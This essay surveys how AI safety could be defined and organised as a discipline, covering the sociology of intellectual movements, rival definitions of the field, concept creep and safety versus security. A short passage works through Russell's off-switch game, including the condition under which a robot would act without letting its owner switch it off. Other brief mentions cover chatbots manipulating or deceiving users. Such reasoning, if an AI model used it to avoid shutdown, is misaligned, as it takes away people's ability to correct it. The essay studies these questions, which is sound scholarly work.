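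The theory is looser than its title suggests. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) argues that it is better described as a set of generalisations about what helps or hinders a movement, since it gives little detail about how particular institutions and networks produce the result. The conditions are also easier to recognise in hindsight, because almost any movement that succeeded had some resources and described itself in words that appealed to some people.

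People in AI safety took an early interest in this work. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, interviewed Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations devoted to extinction risk from AI. Asked who might put the theory to practical use, Frickel suggested academics who want to change the direction of their field, though he thought the theory was still too undeveloped to serve as a recipe. He also thought scientists are largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, good ideas are necessary but not sufficient, and ideas win when their supporters build alliances. He gave the example of climate change, where deniers organised first and blocked policy for years despite the evidence.

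### Drawing the line

Once a movement has gained some academic territory, it has to decide whom to exclude. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, coined the term "boundary-work" for how scientists do this in public. They credit science with characteristics chosen to distinguish it from a rival activity. They may want to take over a rival's territory, deny rivals money and posts, or prevent government interference. Gieryn expected to find the same behaviour between disciplines. The historian Robert Kohler had called disciplines "political institutions that demarcate areas of academic territory".

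One of his cases is the dispute over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, each responsible for a mental faculty such as benevolence or wit, and that a larger organ means a stronger faculty. They claimed they could judge a person's character by feeling the bumps on the skull. Their leading advocate in the city, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a serious scientist until at least 1820, but the medical school's anatomists wanted to exclude him from science.

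The anatomists accused the phrenologist George Combe of pursuing religious and political aims under cover of science. He replied that science extended to such matters and could settle religious questions too. They also disagreed about evidence. Combe held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton, who sided with the anatomists, took measurements and found the opposite. Combe answered that precise measurements didn't matter because phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. When Hamilton challenged him to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology, Combe said that the experts were prejudiced and invited the public to look at heads for themselves.

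The anatomists won their dispute with the phrenologists. Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely let them discuss their work. Combe also could not get a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Phrenologists did not become part of physiological psychology, although it later adopted some of their ideas.

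Gieryn thinks the anatomists were defending their reputations, their authority as experts, and a division of labour in which they studied the body while moral philosophers studied the mind. He doesn't accuse them of bad faith. Science really is both practical and theoretical, for example, and its spokesmen emphasise whichever side serves them at the time. The dispute over whether fairness in bank lending is part of AI safety looks similar. Each side accuses the other of moving the boundary for its own advantage. Both could be right, but that wouldn't settle where the boundary should be.

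### Ways of working that outlast a project

Excluding rivals doesn't give people a way to work together, and many large scientific projects end when their grant does. In *Repertoires*, Leonelli and Ankeny (2015) asked how a project can become a lasting research community, and they developed their answer in a second *Repertoires* paper (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2016). A repertoire is a combination of skills, habits, materials, funding arrangements and ideas that fit together well enough for other groups to learn and reuse them. The word comes from the performing arts. Jazz musicians who share a repertoire know the same songs and how to play them together.

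Their main example is research on model organisms, the few species that dominate laboratory biology, such as the fruit fly and the small weed *Arabidopsis*. Biologists who worked on these species set up stock centres that sent out standard specimens, and databases that anyone could use. They shared data and techniques before publication and persuaded governments to fund research with no immediate use. These arrangements supported each other, since few laboratories would have kept sharing their materials without public money to cover the work. The *Arabidopsis* researchers copied much of this from colleagues who studied a small worm.

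Mouse researchers tried to do the same and failed. They far outnumber researchers on any other of these organisms, but in recent decades most of their work took place in private facilities under strict regulation and intellectual property rules. They never established comparable stock centres and databases with free access. They still made important discoveries, and Ankeny and Leonelli say that a group can produce knowledge without any repertoire. Such a group has no easy way to coordinate or to pass on its way of working.

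A repertoire can bring together people who have no theory in common. Ankeny and Leonelli count clinical trials among the successful repertoires, and a cancer trial can bring together surgeons, radiotherapists and statisticians. The trial comes with procedures, funding and a view of what counts as medical evidence, and a hospital elsewhere can adopt the whole arrangement.

It is less clear that repertoires can distinguish disciplines, since a community may use several repertoires and share any of them with other communities. Dietrich and Crowe (2018), in *Repertoires and the Problem of Piecemeal Change*, add that a repertoire seldom persists or changes as a whole, because its components vary separately. Sample (2016), in *Silent Performances*, objects that Ankeny and Leonelli still view science too much from the inside and omit some of the wider social elements that shape research.

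### The trouble with astrology

Most people would see astrology as a reason to reject the view that institutions are enough to make a field a discipline. Astrology has journals, schools that award diplomas, and people who make a living from it, so on that view it seems to be a discipline.

A sociologist can reply that astrology lacks the institutions that matter most. Universities today don't advertise posts for astrologers, and astrologers have no say in how research councils spend their money. But medieval universities did teach astrology, some of them as part of medicine, and they must have stopped partly because astrologers' predictions were no good. The sociologist's reply leaves this out, and Gieryn's account of Edinburgh has the same gap. The anatomists had an interest in excluding Combe, but Hamilton's measurements were also a reason to disbelieve him, and Combe's retreat to an "estimative"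 science was a poor answer regardless of anyone's interests.

Institutions don't guarantee knowledge. Ankeny and Leonelli include both Freudian psychoanalysis and clinical trials among their examples of successful repertoires. Freud trained pupils who carried his methods abroad, and psychoanalysis became well established in Britain and the United States in the 1950s and 1960s. This explains how psychoanalysis spread, but not whether it is true or cures patients. For this reason, Leydesdorff (2009) argues in *Scientific Communication and Cognitive Codification* that the content of a science varies independently of its social organisation. He concludes that a sociologist who studies only the organisation will miss part of what holds a science together.

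Astrology shows that neither a subject nor a set of institutions is enough to make a discipline. It has a definite subject, the influence of the stars and planets on human lives, but that influence does not exist, and astrologers have found ways to carry on regardless. A research community also needs standards by which its members can find out that they are wrong, and a journal may or may not enforce these standards.

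A community still seems to need institutions to last. Mendel had no community of geneticists to take up his law, and it lay unused for more than thirty years. An outsider can also check for institutions without judging whether the research is good. The works discussed here suggest five things to look for.

1. A journal of record. People in the field expect each other to read it, and its editors choose referees who know the field. Papers scattered across other disciplines' journals don't meet this criterion, however good they are.

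2. A regular meeting or a society. Frickel and Gross would look here for the places where a movement recruits. The meeting should be able to continue after its founders leave, and its members should decide who speaks, which Combe never achieved at the British Association.

3. A route of training. A newcomer can take a degree, or something equivalent, and teachers elsewhere would recognise what she has learned. A summer course may attract people to a field, but few could become competent researchers through it alone.

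4. An academic job market. Several universities advertise posts in the field by name and hire people who trained at the others. This is Abbott's test, and a single institute that employs its own former students doesn't pass it.

5. Control over the review and funding of its own work. Researchers in the field referee its papers and advise on its grants, so that a newcomer needs their good opinion more than anyone else's. A field can meet the other four criteria and still fail this one if most of its money comes from a patron who might lose interest.

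## Defining AI safety by the harms it aims to prevent

Journals and job markets can keep a group of researchers together, but editors still need a rule for deciding which papers count as AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a very simple one, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this rule, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The size and timing of the harm don't matter, and neither do the researcher's methods, so an audit of a hiring model counts as AI safety research.

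Many AI safety researchers would agree with this if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the same researchers often apply a different rule in practice. They borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between the manifest concept, which people believe they are using, and the operative concept, which determines what they apply a word to. For example, a club's members may sincerely describe it as open to the whole town but invite only their friends.

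### Two narrower definitions

According to the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harms from future AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this view in many places, sometimes alongside the broader one. Wikipedia's article on AI safety first defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that existential risk is its particular concern. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, begins a well-known introduction to the subject with autonomous agents that are much more intelligent than people and have goals that conflict with ours.

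Ngo writes about "AGI safety" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), so he could be describing a separate, smaller field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think he means AI safety under another name. They add that their arguments apply to any attempt to set up a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever people call it.

The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers look for ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each is, and recommend changes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this view in a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who hoped that a common engineering approach would bring AI ethics and AI safety researchers together. The view is distinct from the Safety Conception only if it means that safety engineering has its own methods and that AI safety consists in applying them to AI. Claiming only that both fields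 try to reduce harm would restate the Safety Conception.

### Two purposes and the arguments from them

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are more interested in what people should mean by "AI safety" than in what they do mean. Philosophers call this kind of inquiry conceptual engineering. They first decide what a concept is for, then look for the definition that best serves that purpose. Haslanger and others have used the method on concepts such as gender, partly for political reasons.

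According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, the concept of AI safety should explain why the research everyone accepts as AI safety belongs to one field, and it should help reduce the harms AI systems cause.

Their argument from the first purpose has four premises.

1. The accepted research programmes have little in common on the surface. Some people ask whether agents in general have reasons to seek power, and others build software that detects unusual inputs. But all of them aim to reduce harm from AI.
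2. A narrower definition leaves out some of this research. Work on robustness, interpretability and training with human ratings concerns present systems as much as future ones, and has no deep conceptual connection with catastrophe. Arguments about power-seeking aren't engineering.
3. A narrower definition also hides similarities between harms. A language model can produce hate speech for the same reason that it can produce bomb-making instructions, which is that it learned from text containing such things. Some of the catastrophes that worry researchers, such as the permanent loss of political power when AI undermines democratic processes, are larger versions of harms that others already study.
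4. A wider definition would let in projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and it is hard to see what would then unite the field.

For the second purpose, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the conceptions.

1. A definition hurts nobody directly, but it affects how people rank a field's projects and whose advice they seek.
2. In a community organised around the Safety Conception, people would rank projects only by how much harm they expect them to prevent. They would consult experts only for what they know about preventing it.
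3. In the other two communities, some useful projects would lose priority automatically, because the harm is too small or too soon, or because the method isn't engineering. Some useful experts would go unheard.
4. A community that ranks projects by its goal alone is likely to get closer to that goal than one that adds a further restriction.

They conclude that the Safety Conception serves both purposes best. They recommend that researchers on social harms and catastrophic harms publish in the same venues, that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders support safety projects that don't mention catastrophe. People don't always follow a definition like this even when they accept it. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), defines AI safety by the harms it mitigates, but the research directions it names include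 scalable oversight, interpretability and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to accept correction), which are all traditional topics. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini chose topics to which philosophers could contribute, though, so the list is only weak evidence of what they count as central.

### Whether an aim can unite research

Suppose two teams study a language model's internal features, using the same model and method and getting the same results. One team hopes to catch models that deceive their users, while the other is curious about how a model stores facts about cities. Under the Safety Conception, the first study is AI safety research and the second isn't, although the same referees could judge both and a reader could learn the same things from either.

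Harding and Kirk-Giannini make nearly the same complaint about the Catastrophic Conception. They point out that two papers could report similar experiments on present systems, and only one might present its results as a lesson about future systems. That claim is independent of what the experiments contribute, so they regard requiring it as a form of gatekeeping. But the aim of reducing harm is also independent of what an experiment contributes, so the complaint seems to count against their own definition too.

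Despite this objection, an aim can help to distinguish research programmes, even if it does badly with single experiments. Darden and Maull didn't count people who bred peas for food as geneticists, even when they made the same crosses as Mendel. A difference in purpose tends to show up in what researchers do next. The team that wants to catch deception will go on to test the model where it has something to gain by lying, while the other team will probably ask it about rivers and mountains.

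It's also unclear whose aim counts. A doctoral student may want a thesis, her supervisor may want to prevent a disaster, and the company that pays them may want a product that customers trust. If an editor goes by the aim stated in a paper's introduction, anyone can join the field by adding a sentence about preventing harm.

Under this definition, work can count as AI safety research even if it fails to prevent harm. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment may make the world less safe, because malicious people would find aligned systems easier to control. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, gives reasons to doubt this. Even if Yum is right, alignment research would still be AI safety research, much as a trial of an ineffective cancer drug is still cancer research.

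The second and third premises of the argument about unity have a related weakness. Research on robustness has no deep connection with catastrophe, but it has none with harm either. A company may want a robust model because failures are expensive. A model can produce hate speech or instructions for building a bomb because of what it learned from its training text, which also explains why it can produce a recipe for soup. The similarity between the two harmful cases comes from how language models work, and would exist even if nobody were worried about harm. That is some evidence that these researchers have a subject in common, which would also weaken the fourth premise, because that subject might unite a wider field.

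### What the definition leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that their definition excludes a good deal of research on AI and society, although some readers will worry that almost any of it could qualify as reducing harm. Researchers on power and legitimacy, for example, ask who is entitled to make the rules that an algorithm enforces, a question that remains even if nobody is worse off under the rules. Others value transparency for its own sake. Someone who works on algorithmic recourse may want to tell a rejected loan applicant what she would have to change to get the loan, information that doesn't necessarily help anyone improve the model. Proposals for accountability are mainly meant to secure justice for people whom AI systems have already harmed. The definition also excludes research on the good that AI could do, such as new forms of political representation.

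A critic could object that losing a say in how other people govern you is itself a harm. If Harding and Kirk-Giannini agreed, their definition would cover much of what they exclude, and the worry that it is trivial would return. If they disagreed, AI safety as they broadly define it would leave out some of the questions that many AI ethics researchers care about most.

They also say that AI safety researchers assume that an outcome is harmful and that somebody could measure whether it has occurred. A project that challenges either assumption often falls outside the field. This matters for Aristotle's looser criterion, by which a science of healthy things needs an account of health. The central thing in the Safety Conception is harm, but the field takes its account of harm from elsewhere, such as moral philosophy or law, whereas doctors study health themselves.

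### Whether a broad field would prevent more harm

The argument from the second purpose depends on inferring how people rank a field's projects from how they define the field, but these are separate decisions. Medicine covers every kind of ill health, yet nobody ranks all medical research in a single list. A broad AI safety community could spend nearly all its money on one fashionable topic. A funder who cares about every harm could also support separate narrow fields for catastrophes and discrimination, and compare them herself.

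The Safety Conception also restricts membership by aim, so it would exclude a project that somebody started out of curiosity, even if the project was likely to reduce harm. Ranking by expected results would favour any project likely to reduce harm, whatever its aim. The second argument therefore implies that a community organised around the Safety Conception should do worse than one with no boundary.

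A specialised community may have advantages that the example of the three imagined communities leaves out. Cancer researchers don't have to show, each time they apply for a grant, that their project would save more lives than mosquito nets. They know the same techniques and can tell good work from bad. A committee that had to compare an unfair hiring score with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster would have a much harder job, and might well prefer whatever it could measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess, which suggests that research on catastrophes could lose the competition for funding in a broad field even if it deserved to win.

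Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. In their broad community, research on catastrophes would have priority only if it did more to reduce harm than other research, and they suspect that it doesn't. Their reply assumes that real committees could make this comparison reasonably well, which is probably the main point a defender of specialisation would dispute. They also expect a wider range of expertise to produce new ideas about all the risks, including the catastrophic ones. That is plausible, but geneticists and cytologists learned a great deal from each other without merging their fields.

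### Keeping a name for extinction risk

Some people who work on extinction risk have a more practical objection. They need a name by which colleagues, recruits and donors can find them, and they have already seen "AI safety" stop serving that purpose. Yudkowsky asked for a separate name for this work, which is less than asking for a separate discipline. Oncology, for example, has its own name but is still part of medicine. Someone could therefore accept Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument against a sharp disciplinary boundary and still want a special word for research on extinction.

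Their version of the Catastrophic Conception also combines two ideas, that the harm is very large and that it comes from future systems. Krueger recalls that people used to contrast "short-term safety" with "long-term safety". He disliked this because it implied that existential risk was far off. Someone who agrees with him can drop the word "future" and define the field by the size of the harm alone. The complaint about gatekeeping would then be much weaker, because a researcher who thought that present systems could cause a catastrophe wouldn't have to argue that her results apply to future ones.

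Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk. He wanted more precise language, and told Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. Albergotti thought that a broad term would drag work on bioweapons into political fights over chatbots and diversity, and make that work less likely to succeed. If he is right, a broad definition has a drawback that none of the imagined communities faces, and this drawback bears directly on the second purpose.

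### What engineers mean by safe

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) adapts an older definition of safety from safety engineering to AI: "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Engineers usually measure risk by combining the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Since no complex technology is perfectly safe, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, to whom, and in return for what. Habli considers this a social decision in which the people affected should take part.

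Engineers have traditionally defined harm as damage to people's bodies and to property, and have more recently included damage to psychological health and the environment. Habli leaves open whether discrimination and misinformation belong to safety or to the wider subject of responsible AI. He wants engineers to consider them where relevant, for instance by avoiding safety measures that worsen inequality.

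Habli defines AI safety as a condition that a system in use can be in, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini define it as a field of research. Someone could accept both definitions and say that AI safety researchers try to bring that condition about. Habli's definition is easier to apply when a system has a clear job. For example, engineers can estimate how often a car will misread a "slow down" sign in fog and what that might lead to. But developers of general-purpose language models often avoid specifying what the models are for, which makes it much harder for engineers to list what could go wrong.

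Some engineers want to extend the definition only as far as their methods reach. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham et al., 2025) proposes adding psychological harms but not systemic ones, such as the ways AI can reproduce injustice across a society, because current safety methods can't handle systemic harms. That seems a reasonable way to decide what safety engineers should do, but a lawyer who can do something about injustice could still be working on AI safety.

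Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, wants AI safety to continue the tradition of safety work in aviation and nuclear power. She would keep extinction on the agenda without letting it dominate. She answers the objection that present-day fixes won't work on a superintelligence by arguing that early aircraft inspections grew into strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. People who worry about extinction will answer that nobody would survive to learn from such a failure.

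### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, take the engineers' definition as a baseline and ask how far people have moved from it. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of words to do with harm. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated and intentional aggression by a more powerful child. Psychologists later extended the word to milder cases, such as single or unintended acts (vertical creep). They also extended it to new kinds of cases, such as adults who shun a colleague and people who intimidate others online (horizontal creep).

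Their baseline is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property and the environment, where harm to health means injury, death or severe psychological damage. They chose it because many writers treat AI safety as an extension of safety science, because industrial standards such as the one for electronics in cars rely on it, and because its meaning is fairly settled. They find horizontal creep towards both systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertical creep in the attention researchers now give to low mood, loneliness and dependence on chatbots.

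Fearnley and Habli mostly attribute the change to the technology. A nuclear plant's control system has clear limits and fails in ways that engineers understand, whereas a chatbot talks to anybody about anything and adapts to each person.

By this baseline, Yudkowsky and the researchers on bias have both stretched an engineering term. But the direction of the creep depends on the starting point. Someone who starts with the mid-2000s writing on superintelligence will see self-driving cars as the later addition, and Nelson thinks the term was broad from the beginning. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are comparing safety in general with AI safety, as well as earlier uses with later ones. They make a good case that people in AI use "safety" more broadly than engineers do, but the evidence that one group's concept has widened over time is weaker.

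Proponents of the wider usage list two benefits. People who assess a system are more likely to look at all its effects and notice how different risks combine. They may also write better safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safe" could mean several things, a developer has to state which harms she has considered and for whom she has reduced them.

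The drawbacks of a broad definition are conflict and overload. After the British government's AI summit in 2023, John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Other researchers dislike AI safety's association with movements such as effective altruism, whose members have done much to promote concern about extinction. Fearnley and Habli also warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present general improvements in a model as advances in safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the same word for a danger of the narrow definition, that companies will talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. Companies could probably do both, so the risk of abuse isn't a reason to prefer either definition. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether concept creep is good or bad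 on balance, but they suggest keeping some distinction between safety and ethics so that it is clear who is responsible for what.

### Rights, democracy and the wider view

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argued that the technical agenda of AI safety was inadequate and called for a sociotechnical one, in which researchers study an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. At the time, big AI companies were said to be investing heavily in AI safety and were also cutting the teams that dealt with harms from their existing products. Lazar and Nelson also included threats to human rights, social justice and democracy among the risks that a safe system must avoid. A sociotechnical researcher studying the hiring model would ask who chose it, whether managers can overrule it, and whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

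Advocates of a sociotechnical approach make two claims, and it is possible to accept only one. The first is that technical work can't make AI safe by itself. Somebody who cares only about extinction could easily agree, since competition between companies may matter as much as anything inside a model. Engineers needn't object either. *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, a reading list from the research institute Data & Society, notes that such approaches have a long history in safety engineering. People like Yudkowsky and Albergotti resist the second claim, that threats to rights and democracy are safety problems.

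Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard Lazar and Nelson as allies, but the Safety Conception is narrower than Lazar and Nelson's view in one respect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Lazar's work on power and legitimacy as an example of research that isn't about harm. A company could damage a democracy by taking decisions that belong to voters, even if it decided well and no voter was worse off. Lazar and Nelson could call that a safety problem, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably call it a different kind of problem.

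People who disagree about this can still work together. Lazar helped to organise a two-day meeting of AI safety and fairness researchers at Stanford in November 2023, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Kirk-Giannini and Krueger both contributed to *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025).

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that different communities can share without agreeing on what it is. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a matter of safety, while a 2024 California bill focused on mass casualties and large financial losses. Wang points out that a model could count as safe under one of these definitions and unsafe under the other. A loose definition may be enough for a workshop or a coalition, but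 an editor needs a more definite one to decide whether to accept a paper.

### Accidents and attacks

Some researchers would limit AI safety to unintended harm and leave deliberate harm to a different field. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

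A message from Alice to Bob illustrates the difference between protecting against accidents and protecting against attacks. Noise on the line might corrupt the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether he gets the same number. This catches accidental changes, but Eve can alter the message and calculate a new checksum. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a code that nobody can produce without a secret key. The damage to the message may be the same in both cases, but the remedies require different expertise.

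Habli makes a similar distinction, but he also asks whether the person who intended the harm was malicious or had a good reason. He asks this because a surgeon intentionally harms a patient's body when she makes an incision, and nobody calls that a security problem.

The proposed line between safety and security divides some ordinary projects. Testing a car's vision on road signs in fog would be safety work, while testing it on signs with misleading stickers would be security work, even though the same engineers may do both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat robustness against attackers as central to AI safety, while Lin and colleagues assign it to security.

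The trial of chatbots and laboratory biology is harder to classify. A novice who wants to make a pathogen intends harm, but she may be able to get an answer from the chatbot just by asking, without stealing, corrupting or disabling anything. Lin and colleagues accept that misuse often falls where the two fields overlap, and that each field depends on the other, since someone who hijacks a car's controls can make it crash. Their distinction is a good guide to which experts a project needs. It matters less for the Safety Conception, because research on accidents and research on attacks can both aim to reduce harm.

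### The six projects

The three conceptions give different results for the six test projects. "Disputed" means that people who accept the same conception could reasonably disagree about the verdict.

| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem on shutdown | In | In | Out |
| Study of a language model's internal features | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
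| Audit of a hiring model for racial bias | Disputed | Out | Disputed |
| Robustness test of a self-driving car's vision | In | Out | In |
| Proposal to license large training runs | In | In | Disputed |
| Trial of chatbots and laboratory biology | In | Disputed | Disputed |

The study of internal features counts as AI safety under the Safety Conception if the researchers want to reduce harm, but not if they are only curious. Under the Catastrophic Conception, they would also have to argue that their findings about a present model will hold for later, more dangerous ones. A safety engineer could accept the study if the researchers were looking for a particular fault, such as a pattern associated with false statements, but general research into how a model works is closer to natural science.

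The hiring audit looks like harm reduction, since unfair scores keep people from getting jobs. But if the auditors mainly want redress for applicants the employer has already rejected, their goal is justice, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini place outside the field. They also note that people disagree about whether anyone can measure fairness. Under the Engineering Conception, the audit could count as a search for hazards, and some writers link algorithmic auditing with safety engineering. An engineer who keeps to the traditional list of harms would exclude the audit, because that list doesn't include discrimination.

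Harding and Kirk-Giannini say the Engineering Conception excludes, for example, licensing by computing power. Kasirzadeh might disagree, since she wants AI policy to borrow from the way aviation regulators certify aircraft. Who is right depends on whether designing a certification scheme is part of safety engineering or something governments do with its results.

The biology trial concerns a catastrophic harm, but the chatbots in it already exist. Someone who takes the word "future" in the Catastrophic Conception strictly would exclude the trial, though most people who worry about engineered pandemics would find that absurd. The trial is hard to place under the Engineering Conception because randomised trials come from medicine. But the experimenters use this one to estimate how much a chatbot adds to a danger, and estimating danger is a large part of safety engineering.

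## Defining AI safety by the systems it studies

A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which has to do with how such models learn. So perhaps AI safety researchers all study the same kind of system, and the wish to prevent harm only explains why they chose it. With a definition based on that system, an editor could judge a paper by its subject without guessing at anyone's motives. The difficulty is choosing the system. Researchers seldom state such definitions formally, but some study goal-directed agents, some study trained neural networks, and some study the relation between a system's goals and those of its designers. A definition could be based on any of these.

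### Agents in general

Defined most abstractly, AI safety is the study of agents, meaning anything that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve some objective. What the agent is made of doesn't matter. Many AI researchers already think of AI in nearly this way. In the slides for *Safe AI* (2023), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a "standard model" of AI, in which a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives.

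A safety researcher who accepts this model will ask what happens when the objective is wrong. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell calls this the King Midas problem. His example is an AI that is given the objective of preventing climate change and eliminates people because they cause it. The example applies whether or not the AI is a neural network. This generality is the definition's main attraction, because a theorem about all agents would also hold for machines nobody has designed yet.

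But people are also agents, and companies may be too, so the definition covers much of economics and decision theory. Adding the word "artificial" would exclude those, but the proofs wouldn't use it. The theorem on shutdown depends on the form of an agent's preferences and would be just as true of a person with the same preferences. The definition also leaves out a good deal, including hiring models, which produce a score without planning anything, and licensing rules, which are about companies.

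Language models are harder to classify. Russell says they don't optimise a fixed objective, because developers train them to imitate what people write. But people write to get things, so he expects a good imitator to end up with human goals of its own. He mentions chatbots that have tried to persuade users to marry them, a goal he considers normal for a human but deviant for a machine. Someone else might say the chatbots only produced the kind of text a lovesick person would write. Researchers would have to settle whether language models have goals before they knew whether the systems they study most were part of their subject.

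### Trained neural networks

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers. During training, a procedure gradually changes these numbers so that the network does better on a set of examples. The developers choose the procedure and the examples, but they don't write the rules the network ends up following, and they may not know what those rules are. AI safety could be the study of what such networks learn and how they behave in situations unlike their training.

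This is a much more definite object of study than agents in general, and it suits most of the experimental work. It also offers an answer to Shapere's question about whether a car that misreads a sign in fog and a hiring model that marks down black applicants have related explanations. Both faults may come from the training examples. The car's developers may have included too few foggy roads, and the hiring model may have learned from the decisions of biased employers. But training examples also explain why the car reads most signs correctly, and an explanation this general gives no reason to study the failures separately from the successes.

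For the same reason, the definition includes almost everyone who works on neural networks, even capabilities researchers, who try to make AI systems able to do more. Defining medicine as the study of the human body would similarly include athletics coaches.

The definition also excludes some research that ought to count. Russell wants developers to build AI from components they understand, combined in ways they can analyse, as engineers do with a nuclear plant. He also proposes "formal oracles", systems that only choose the next valid step in a proof or calculation. An oracle could output only what follows from the information people had given it, so it couldn't lie to them. If developers replaced today's networks with such systems and the result was safe, this would be one of the greatest successes AI safety could have, yet the definition would put that work outside the field.

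### The system's goals and its designers' goals

The third possible subject is alignment in the strict sense, a match between the goals a system pursues and the goals someone intends for it. AI safety would then be the study of when this relation holds, why it fails and how to bring it about. Other sciences also study relations. Epidemiologists who work on infection, for example, study how a germ and a population affect each other, which they can't learn from the germ alone.

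Russell's "assistance games" show what such a science could be like. In these games, a machine has to act in a person's interests but doesn't know exactly what those interests are. Suppose a robot estimates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. But it can also wait for its owner, who knows whether the plan is good. She will let a good plan proceed and switch the robot off before a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points, and the robot does best if it leaves her able to switch it off.

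This result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the owner's reliability. If the robot is already certain that the plan is good, it gains nothing by waiting. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. This falls below 2 once she is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, and the robot would then do better, by its own calculation, to act without her. Russell accepts that his programme needs a better understanding of how irrational real people are. He adds that people's preferences can change, so a machine might learn to satisfy its owner by manipulating what she wants.

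The definition leaves out failures that have nothing to do with goals. A car that misreads a sign in fog may have exactly the goals its designers want. The definition also doesn't specify whose goals matter. A chatbot that helps a terrorist is doing what its user wants, though presumably not what its designers want, and an employer may get exactly the hiring model it asked for. For this reason, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which draws lessons from real accidents, treats the designers' intentions as too narrow a standard. It recommends that people with a stake in a system deliberate about what it must do to be safe, instead of leaving this to a few developers and entrepreneurs.

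A defender of the definition could reply that a system should be aligned with everyone it affects. But failing to serve all of their interests is hard to distinguish from harm. The definition would then be close to the Safety Conception, and it would no longer set the field's boundary by the systems it studies.

### What the Alignment Journal accepts

The scope that the Alignment Journal, a new philanthropically funded journal, published in 2026 is probably the most explicit attempt so far to say what belongs in this kind of research. The journal's stated practical aim is to clarify and address the challenges of designing a superintelligent AI aligned with human values. Its editors chose the journal's subject matter, the scientific foundations of "understanding, predicting, and steering" AI systems, to serve that aim.

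The editors also have an unusual rule that the significance of a paper's main claim must survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". (A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models.) A theorem, a proof that something is impossible, a protocol with an analysed guarantee, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong" can pass. Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. The editors would also like more negative results, including failed attempts at formalisation, as long as the authors can explain why they failed.

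The editors say they reject, without sending to referees, interpretability papers that report what someone found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Suppose a team finds a pattern that represents cities in one language model, and shows that suppressing it stops the model from correctly locating Paris. The editors would reject this paper because its claim is almost entirely about that one model. The paper would pass if the team instead proved that any method like theirs must miss a certain sort of pattern, and used the same model as an illustration. Both versions examine the same network with the same instruments, so the rule seems to select a style of work rather than a subject.

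The rule can't pick out a subject by itself, since Pythagoras's theorem would still hold if every AI model were deleted. It would also be a strange rule for some other sciences, such as geology, because most of what geologists know is about the Earth and would lose its significance if the Earth no longer existed.

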